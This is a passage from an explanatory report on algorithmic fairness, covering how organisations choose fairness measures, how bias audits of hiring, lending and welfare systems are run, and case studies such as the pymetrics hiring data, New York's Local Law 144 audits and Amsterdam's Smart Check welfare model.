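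Along with equal opportunity, the hospital needs a minimum detection rate, so that it cannot close a gap between groups by missing more cancers in the better-served group. It also needs a way to find the cancers the model missed, since only people the model selects get a biopsy. The hospital could follow everyone's later diagnoses or test a random sample of those not selected.

The main drawback is more false alarms for healthy people in the group the measure is meant to help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people in group B have the disease and the model finds 80% of them, compared with 90% in group A. Lowering the threshold for group B finds ten more cases but raises the group's false positive rate from 5% to 12%. The hospital then calls back another 693 healthy people, or about 69 for each additional case found. This may be worthwhile if the follow-up is a blood test, but much less so if it is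 surgery. Better data on group B could help the model find those cases with fewer false alarms.

### Shortlisting for jobs

An employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview. Interview places are limited, so shortlisting one person usually means leaving out another. The available labels are past hiring decisions or managers' ratings, which may reflect prejudice, and people disagree about what makes a good employee. When there is no reliable ground truth, Ruf and Detyniecki's tree leads to demographic parity or its conditional version. Buijsman's guideline for jobs favours the conditional version. This also fits common sense, since a hospital hiring surgeons need not shortlist people without a medical degree.

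The employer should therefore compare shortlisting rates among applicants who meet the job's requirements. In the United States, it can use the results to choose between models before using one, but not to set separate cut-offs by race or sex.

Conditional parity can hold even when the requirements themselves are biased. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer counts only people with five years of unbroken employment as qualified. If 80 men and 40 women meet this condition and the employer shortlists half of each group, conditional parity holds exactly. But the employer has shortlisted 40% of all the men and 20% of all the women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer should therefore include only requirements that it can show the job needs, and should report the overall rates as well.

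### Who should choose?

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) notes that data scientists, not the people affected, tend to choose both the fairness measure and the groups it compares. Many developers make no deliberate choice. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 practitioners used ordinary performance figures as a substitute for fairness measures, and only three reported using explicit fairness measures. Six regarded fairness as negotiable.

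Software for measuring fairness has been available for years, but its users still have to choose the measure. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built the Compass into an auditing tool called *FairCompass*, cite earlier research in which practitioners felt unqualified to decide and saw fairness as extra work with little reward. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) also cites research on gaps between what such tools offer and what practitioners need.

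People affected by a system may choose different fairness measures from experts. *I think this is fair* (2025) let participants pick from eight measures or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definitions 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Experts, by contrast, often prefer group measures such as demographic parity, which are easier to apply. Many participants also used different measures for different features of the same data, and ten used three.

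These preferences are hard to interpret. Counterfactual fairness is easy to describe in a sentence, but applying it requires a disputed causal model, which participants may not have meant to endorse. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked people about individual rather than group fairness because answers about group measures might partly reflect respondents' mathematical ability. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* says that earlier tools for involving the public relied on the untested assumption that people understood the measures.

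A regulator could prescribe a procedure for choosing a fairness measure instead of prescribing the measure itself. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a standard roadmap such as the Compass could make choices easier to document and cheaper to audit, if people who know the context can refine it. Two of the researchers worked at the credit agency SCHUFA, which would presumably have to follow such a roadmap. Courts can rule out unlawful choices only after someone sues.

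The choice of a fairness measure is best shared among several groups. People who may face a system's decisions can say how a mistake would harm them without understanding any formula. A borrower knows how a default affects a family, and a patient knows what it is like to wait weeks for a biopsy. Developers can estimate how often each mistake will happen under each measure. But the interests of those affected conflict, for example between defendants and possible victims of crime, and a company shouldn't settle such a conflict in private. For public systems at least, an accountable authority should make the final choice, within limits set by law, and give its reasons.

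### Writing the choice down

Leslie and colleagues recommend publishing those reasons in a "Fairness Position Statement", which also names the fairness measures used in the model and explains them in plain language. The project team considers whether the measures suit the use and are technically feasible, makes its choice, and then prepares the statement. The team should also make sure that the choice is lawful, with expert advice where necessary, and let everyone affected review the statement. Ruf and Detyniecki would publish the whole path through their decision tree, with a reason for each answer, so that a critic can identify the step that seems wrong.

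A useful statement should also specify the groups, the source of the outcome data and its known faults, the largest gap the organisation will accept, and what happens if the gap is larger. It should report the results for the measures the organisation rejected, answer the best objection to the choice, and say whom the organisation consulted.

For the screening programme, the central passage might read: "We aim to find at least 85% of cancers in every ethnic group, with detection rates no more than five percentage points apart. We chose this target because a late diagnosis can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means one more scan. We call back more healthy people from the group with the least data in order to reach this level there. We will review this choice when we have two years of follow-up diagnoses."

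## How is a fairness audit carried out, and how far can its result be trusted?

A hospital that promises to find at least 85% of cancers in every ethnic group needs an auditor to check whether it does. The auditor can use records of past decisions or invented test cases. The result depends on which records she gets, how she sorts people into groups and how she allows for chance, so two honest auditors can reach different conclusions about the same system.

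### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer asks an auditor to examine software that scores CVs. She first decides which version of the software, which jobs, which period and which stages of hiring to examine. Looking only at the end of the process can miss disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a stage-by-stage analysis found five disparities. The impact ratio by sex was 0.79 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

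The auditor then negotiates what she can access. With records of real applicants, she can measure what happened to them. If she can also run the software, she can test it with altered CVs. If she can see the training data and the models the developer rejected, she can look for the causes of any bias. She also needs to know each applicant's race and sex, which the employer may not have recorded.

The auditor should choose a measure that matches how the employer uses the score. If the employer interviews everyone above 80 points, she should compare the share of each group above 80, not the average scores. A statistical test then estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. If chance is unlikely to explain it, she looks for the cause by repeating the comparison for each job and stage, and by checking how the results change when the developer removes an input or changes the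 prediction target.

The auditor's report should give the number of people in each group as well as the ratios, how many people she left out and why, and who ran the calculations. The steps are the same for a robot, though some test cases have to be physical.

### Guessing people's race

Auditors often have to estimate race because nobody asked for it. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, report that many US lenders use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It became common after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, indicated that it was acceptable. BISG starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where she lives:

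P(race ∣ surname, place) is proportional to P(race ∣ surname) × P(place ∣ race).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and her neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2, so the estimated probability that she is Black is one-third. The auditor can assign her to the more likely group, or count her as one-third of a Black applicant and two-thirds of a white one.

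Random mistakes in group labels make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor mislabels a random quarter of each group, the approval rate is 45% for the people she labels Black and 55% for those she labels white. The ratio rises to 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

Mistakes that are not random can exaggerate the disparity instead. BISG is most likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those applicants are richer and get more approvals than other Black applicants, mislabelling them makes the estimated Black approval rate too low. An auditor can estimate such errors by asking a sample of applicants to state their race and comparing their answers with the BISG guesses.

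Lenders can similarly estimate a borrower's sex from their first name, but they have no accepted method for estimating most other traits, such as disability. Black and colleagues argue that BISG has also given lenders a reason not to ask borrowers about race. US law adds to this reluctance, because a lender that collects the information must test for discrimination.

### Chance and sample size

Even with perfect labels, a ratio on its own can mislead. Two invented employers show how:

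| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) |
| Group B selected | 7 of 50 (14%) | 3,600 of 20,000 (18%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| *z* | 1.04 | 5.10 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 30% | about 1 in 3 million |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The usual test divides the gap between the two selection rates by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance:

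*z* = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)].

Here *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its size and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, but selecting three more people from group B would have made the rates equal. The test does not rule out discrimination either, because the confidence interval is compatible with both severe discrimination against group B and none. If the employer had selected 28 of 200 people from group B, also 14%, the difference would have been barely significant.

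The second employer passes the four-fifths rule, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and 400 fewer people in group B got through. Whether a gap of two percentage points matters is a moral and legal question, which cannot be settled with a significance test. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and its uncertainty.

When there are more than two groups or outcomes, Gursoy and Kakadiaris use a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each cell of a table of groups and outcomes with the count expected if group made no difference. They then measure the strength of the association and look for the cells that differ most from their expected counts. For the test to be reliable, at least 80% of cells should have an expected count of five or more. Expected counts for small minorities are often lower than this, so an auditor may be unable to draw firm conclusions about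 the people most at risk.

### How pooling hides bias

Combining data from different jobs gives a larger sample, but it can hide a disparity.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.6 |
| Receptionist | 36 of 200 (18%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 96 of 400 (24%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 1.0 |

The gap in each job is statistically significant (*z* = 2.8), but the pooled figures show perfect parity. The software's preference for female receptionists does not help a woman who wants to be a technician.

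### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in real hiring data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, which was on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

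pymetrics had previously pooled all its applicants and found no ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, with a ratio of 0.90 between Black and white applicants. They then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines on employee selection did. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96.

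Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by strength of evidence and sets a stricter threshold when few positions show a clear difference. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants, instead of 82.

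| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Missing recommendations | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

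The last row shows how many more people from each group the models would have recommended for those positions if they had selected that group at the same rate as the most-selected group. For Black applicants, this shortfall is 7.5% of their applications. It measures the harm better than the 25.9%, which also includes applications that succeeded or would have failed anyway.

Even pooling positions within an occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 8 of 48 positions had adverse impact on them. Differences by sex alone were rare: 17 positions disadvantaged women and one disadvantaged men. But half of Black women applied to at least one position that had adverse impact on Black women.

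pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and the games did not ask about race. The researchers could not see how it developed the models, so they cannot say why this failed or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Nor did they have any measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot tell whether employers could have justified these disparities in court.

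Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers had to exclude the rest, along with all positions with too little data, so they think they undercounted the affected applications. The rate of adverse impact could still be higher or lower among people who did not answer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

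### Rejected by every employer

The same data can be used to check whether applicants are rejected repeatedly when employers share a vendor, the danger described earlier for lenders that use the same model. Some employers shared models, 42 in total. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected half of its applicants, a higher rate than the average position's, these figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. The differences from the actual figures are far too large to be chance, though the ten-position figure comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. About 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

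Repeated rejection does not prove that the shared vendor was at fault, because independent employers would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were less suitable for every job. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally attractive, which removed much of the variation in quality that would make employers agree about real applicants. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess in repeated rejections at pymetrics came from using one vendor.

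The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. At least 52 models recommended each of these 939 applicants. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

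### Changing only the name

Auditors who cannot get records like these can use paired-input tests, as Collier did at St George's. The method comes from housing enforcement. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how investigators sent buyers of different races but similar means to the same estate agents to see whether they were shown different homes. Such tests are easy to run on software, because an auditor can submit thousands of CVs twice, changing only the name.

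Testing each CV under both names also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 CVs under both names, 40 only under a white-sounding name and 20 only under a Black-sounding name. The selection rates are 34% and 32%. A gap that small between two separate groups of 1,000 people could easily be due to chance. But with paired CVs, the auditor can ignore the 940 that got the same result under both names. If the names made no difference, the other 60 would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time. The auditor should use many names, since a single name may also suggest age or social class.

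In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used this approach on language models that matched CVs to job descriptions. The models usually ranked CVs with white-sounding names above the same CVs with Black-sounding names, and also tended to favour men's names. A year later, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested newer chatbots and found that they favoured Black and female candidates when the instructions included realistic details about the employer. An auditor therefore cannot assume which group a model will favour, or that a result from a simple prompt will hold for a realistic one. The two experiments used different kinds of model and different tasks, so they do not show that bias reversed over time.

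Some tests now cover models that take actions rather than just rank people. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives language-model agents invented profiles with names that signal race and sex. Its lending test records whether the agent approves a loan and what interest rate it offers, since an agent could approve all groups equally often but charge some higher interest. The benchmark is a screen to run before release, but passing it is not enough to clear a system for use. Invented profiles cannot show how a system treats an employer's real applicants.

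### Judging people from their faces

Models that interpret images raise a further problem, because they should not answer some questions about a photograph. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight models that process images and text. They asked each model 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions included enough information to answer, such as the fact that a candidate met all the requirements. Others asked whether the person looked like a criminal or was in pain, and the right answer was "cannot tell".

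The gaps between groups were mostly small, averaging 1 to 3 percentage points. The larger problem was that models judged people without evidence. Llama-3.2-Vision gave an unsupported answer to 99% of the questions about roles or conditions that a face cannot reveal. The gap between groups was only 0.7 points, so the model would have scored well on a test that only compared groups. Ovis2.5, the best model on the multiple-choice questions, gave the right answer 93.8% of the time, including "cannot tell" where appropriate.

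A small gap between groups can also be a large ratio. InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers to healthcare questions about 0.1% of the time for Asian faces and 0.9% for Black faces, a ninefold difference. Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting both the gap and the ratio, but they give no confidence intervals. With 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is a single answer, and one more would have halved the ratio. The photographs also show different people, so differences in lighting or expression could explain some gaps. This is less of a problem in tests that change only a name.

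### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make audits of hiring software routine. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

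A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

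Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 published impact ratios in an earlier collection were above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But an employer with bad results has a strong reason to keep them private, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a low ratio could help applicants win a lawsuit for much more. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked demographic data, combined data in unclear ways or used artificial test data, and that the tools could often fail the four-fifths rule after accounting for people missing from the data.

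In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city had found minimal non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, as DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

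### Reading one vendor's audit

Eightfold, whose software rates job candidates from zero to five stars, has published more than most vendors. Its *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) states "We passed" and covers assessments from 2024 and 2025. Men's impact ratio was 0.96, the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.94, and the lowest for any combination of race and sex was 0.88.

Most candidates are missing from these figures. Eightfold excluded 75 million records (76% of the total) because it did not know the candidate's sex, and 86 million (85%) because it did not know the candidate's race. Suppose that among candidates who state their sex, 60% of men and 60% of women score above the median, but among the three-quarters who do not, 60% of men and 40% of women score above it. The audit would report a ratio of 1.0, while the true ratio across all candidates would be 0.75. Nothing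 suggests that Eightfold has such a gap, but its audit could not detect one.

The audit also used the law's above-median measure. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. Eightfold counted candidates at the median as well as above it, and with only eleven possible ratings, many candidates may be tied at the median. That may be why more than 60% of every group passed a threshold meant to divide candidates in half. The published figures also pool all jobs, which is how disparities at pymetrics stayed hidden.

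Eightfold's summary also wrongly states that women scored higher than men in every racial group. Its table shows 62.1% for Asian women and 64.1% for Asian men.

The auditor, BABL AI, charged a fixed fee regardless of its opinion. But Eightfold ran the tests itself, and BABL AI assessed the results. BABL AI's method, described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), resembles a financial audit, in which the auditor checks a company's evidence against set criteria. BABL AI also reviewed how Eightfold manages the risk of bias, a check the law does not require. Its "pass" means that Eightfold met the audit's criteria. Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias.

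### How lenders test their models

Large US lenders have tested for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this testing. Every regulated lender they heard from had a team responsible for the tests, which is not true of companies in many other fields.

A lender typically begins by ranking its models by risk, with those used to approve or price loans at the top. Staff then check each input for links to protected traits, and some lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Staff also test high-risk models for disparate impact, using impact ratios or differences in average scores. If the disparity is too large, they look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well.

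The quality of that search varies widely. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This is easy to explain to a regulator but works poorly for complex models, since the remaining inputs can often replace the one removed. A few lenders instead train thousands of models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of accuracy. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because lenders let models get several per cent worse over time before retraining them.

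Many lenders also keep fairness test results from the people who build the model, for fear of using race illegally. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but were not told what was wrong with it. Even when the fairness team finds a better model, business executives can reject it.

Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators regularly examined them, not because they feared lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". New York's agency, by contrast, has no power to investigate employers proactively. But supervision depends on which government is in power. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its main rule on lending discrimination, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute to cover it. The interviews did not include smaller lenders, and interviewees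 may have described their own work too favourably.

### Access and independence

An auditor's independence does little to make an audit reliable if the company controls what she sees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A company can choose an auditor who asks for less, or supply the data that make its model look best. A fixed fee does not prevent this, because an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the company. Bank examiners, by contrast, do not depend on the bank for work and can demand records.

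An auditor who can only submit test cases can still find evidence of bias. If a model repeatedly gives the same CV a lower score under a different name, the name affects the score, whatever the developer says about the model's training. But the auditor cannot tell how many real applicants this harms, because that depends on who applies and what score the employer requires. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may discriminate through an input the auditor did not change.

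Records of real decisions can show how large a disparity is, but not whether a fairer model was available. To determine that, an auditor needs to see the alternatives the developer considered or have the data to build her own. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who could have pymetrics rerun its models, had neither. Their agreement with the company protected their independence. pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and ask them to remove confidential information, but it could not block the findings.

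pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for the largest online platforms.

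## Does a system that passes a check stay fair in use?

An audit describes a system as it was when it was tested, so passing one does not guarantee that the system will stay fair in use. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, found that it was biased against migrants, and corrected it. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications, a bias appeared in the opposite direction.

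### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city opened its files to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, which investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes the process that Smart Check was meant to improve. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping for fewer investigations and a larger share that found wrongdoing.

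The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
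|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, in the table's second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is practical because an agency can calculate it by checking only the people it flagged. But it can understate the risk to innocent people in a group where more people warrant investigation, because a smaller proportion of that group is innocent. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others warranted investigation. Even if the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants had fallen to 13.7%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

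In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

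To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and investigators found problems with 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones. The team can give each non-Western applicant with a problem a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each one without a problem a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. For Western applicants, it swaps the two weights. Half of each group then has a problem in the weighted data, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting problems.

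After the real reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promised close monitoring.

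### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In late November the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

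Nobody has established why the bias reversed, though chance may account for part of it. If, for example, half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 146 of 800 women and 120 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but *z* would be only 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. A better reason for ending the pilot is that it found no more problems than caseworkers did, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination.

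Amsterdam had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision".

### Three places to correct a system

Reweighting changes the training data, but a developer can instead change the training objective, for example by adding a penalty when the model makes more errors about one group, or change only the thresholds. In the loan table, the lender approves 560 people in group A and 380 in group B. It can reach demographic parity by lowering the threshold for group B or raising it for group A. Suppose 40 of the next 180 applicants by score in group B would repay, as would 130 of the 180 lowest-scoring borrowers in group A.

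| | Approved, A | Approved, B | Creditworthy people approved, A | Creditworthy people approved, B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 560 | 380 | 480 | 240 | 400 |
| Lower threshold for B | 560 | 560 | 480 | 280 | 500 |
| Higher threshold for A | 380 | 380 | 350 | 240 | 480 |

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, whereas reweighting and penalties need that information only during training. This matters legally because US law forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex in hiring. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts (2026) explains that Dutch equal treatment law allows a protected trait to be an explicit factor in a decision only in a few cases. These include proportionate measures to reduce an existing disadvantage of women or ethnic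 minorities. She adds that such preferential treatment is hard to distinguish from preventing discrimination when a gap reflects inequality in society. A correction made during training may therefore also need a justification.

Weerts's more basic objection is that all three methods act on a gap without regard to its cause. If prejudiced recruiters produced the training labels, nobody knows which CVs they marked down, so equalising error rates against those labels could help the right people only by luck. Smart Check had a similar weakness, because its labels came from past investigators and the city admitted that those labels were open to interpretation. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public sector reported using these methods. They preferred to look for the cause of a gap and fix it, for instance by collecting new cases at random.

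### Equality at someone's expense

In the last row of the loan example, parity comes from refusing 130 creditworthy people in group A, and nobody in group B gains a loan. This option still results in fewer mistakes than the one in the row above, so software told to choose between the two while keeping as much accuracy as possible would choose the last row.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that such levelling down follows from measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. This measure doesn't distinguish between closing the gap by helping one group and closing it by harming the other. They consider levelling down especially hard to defend in medicine, where accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself, and they think it wastes a chance to improve disadvantaged people's position. In a fraud system, levelling down could mean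 accusing more innocent Dutch people until they are accused as often as innocent migrants.

The objection applies only to losses that don't help the other group. It doesn't apply when an employer has a fixed number of interview places, because one applicant's loss then makes another's gain possible. Some people also value equality enough to accept a loss that helps nobody directly, perhaps because unequal treatment marks a group as inferior. But a developer who relies on that argument has to make it openly, and running an automatic search for parity does not count as making it.

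Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose minimum rates instead, like the hospital's 85% target for cancer detection. A lender could require its system to approve at least 85% of creditworthy applicants in every group. It could not meet this target by refusing more people, but it would probably make more bad loans.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Developers can sometimes reduce gaps between groups without making a system noticeably worse. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas pointed out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their predictions about individuals. Some will have smaller gaps between groups than others, and a developer can choose one of these without using anyone's group at the moment of decision.

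If a less discriminatory model exists, an organisation that uses a more discriminatory one is harder to defend. According to Weerts, an alternative can count as reasonable under Europe's necessity test even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well, and a court could ask an organisation to show that it took reasonable steps to look for one.

Searching many models for the fairest one has limits. If the prediction target is associated with a protected trait, every sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association. Weerts concludes that an organisation that cannot justify the resulting gap between groups needs a new target. The model that scores fairest out of a thousand on one set of test cases may also have done well there partly by luck, so the developer should test it on cases that played no part in the choice.

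### When the population or the purpose changes

A model can become unfair even if its code doesn't change. In Smart Check's training data, more than half the people warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. An invented example shows how such a difference can undo the result of a fairness check.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25% | 20% |
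| Innocent people in the test data | 40% | 50% |
| Wrongly flagged, test data | 10% | 10% |
| Innocent people in use | 95% | 95% |
| Wrongly flagged, in use | 23.8% | 19.0% |

The model passes the city's chosen measure in testing but fails it in use, even though its false positive rates stay the same. The total number of people wrongly flagged also roughly doubles. Lighthouse Reports thinks Smart Check's threshold was too low for the real population, which would explain the extra investigations. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

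Labels can also go out of date. If a new law changes who qualifies for a benefit, past decisions no longer show who should receive it. Some of Weerts's interviewees therefore want to store the reason for each decision, so they can tell which old cases still apply. Amsterdam later decided to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council. A model trained to find any application worth investigating would have been a poor fit for that policy.

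Using a model for a new purpose can do as much damage, even if the law stays the same. If a city department used a model that predicts payment problems to offer people debt advice, someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter. If another department used the same scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud, the same error could lead to a visit from an inspector. The first department's fairness check would be little evidence that the second use was fair.

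### Officials who follow some scores and not others

Smart Check was supposed to be only advisory. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Such steps can catch errors, but they can also add a bias that no test of the model would detect.

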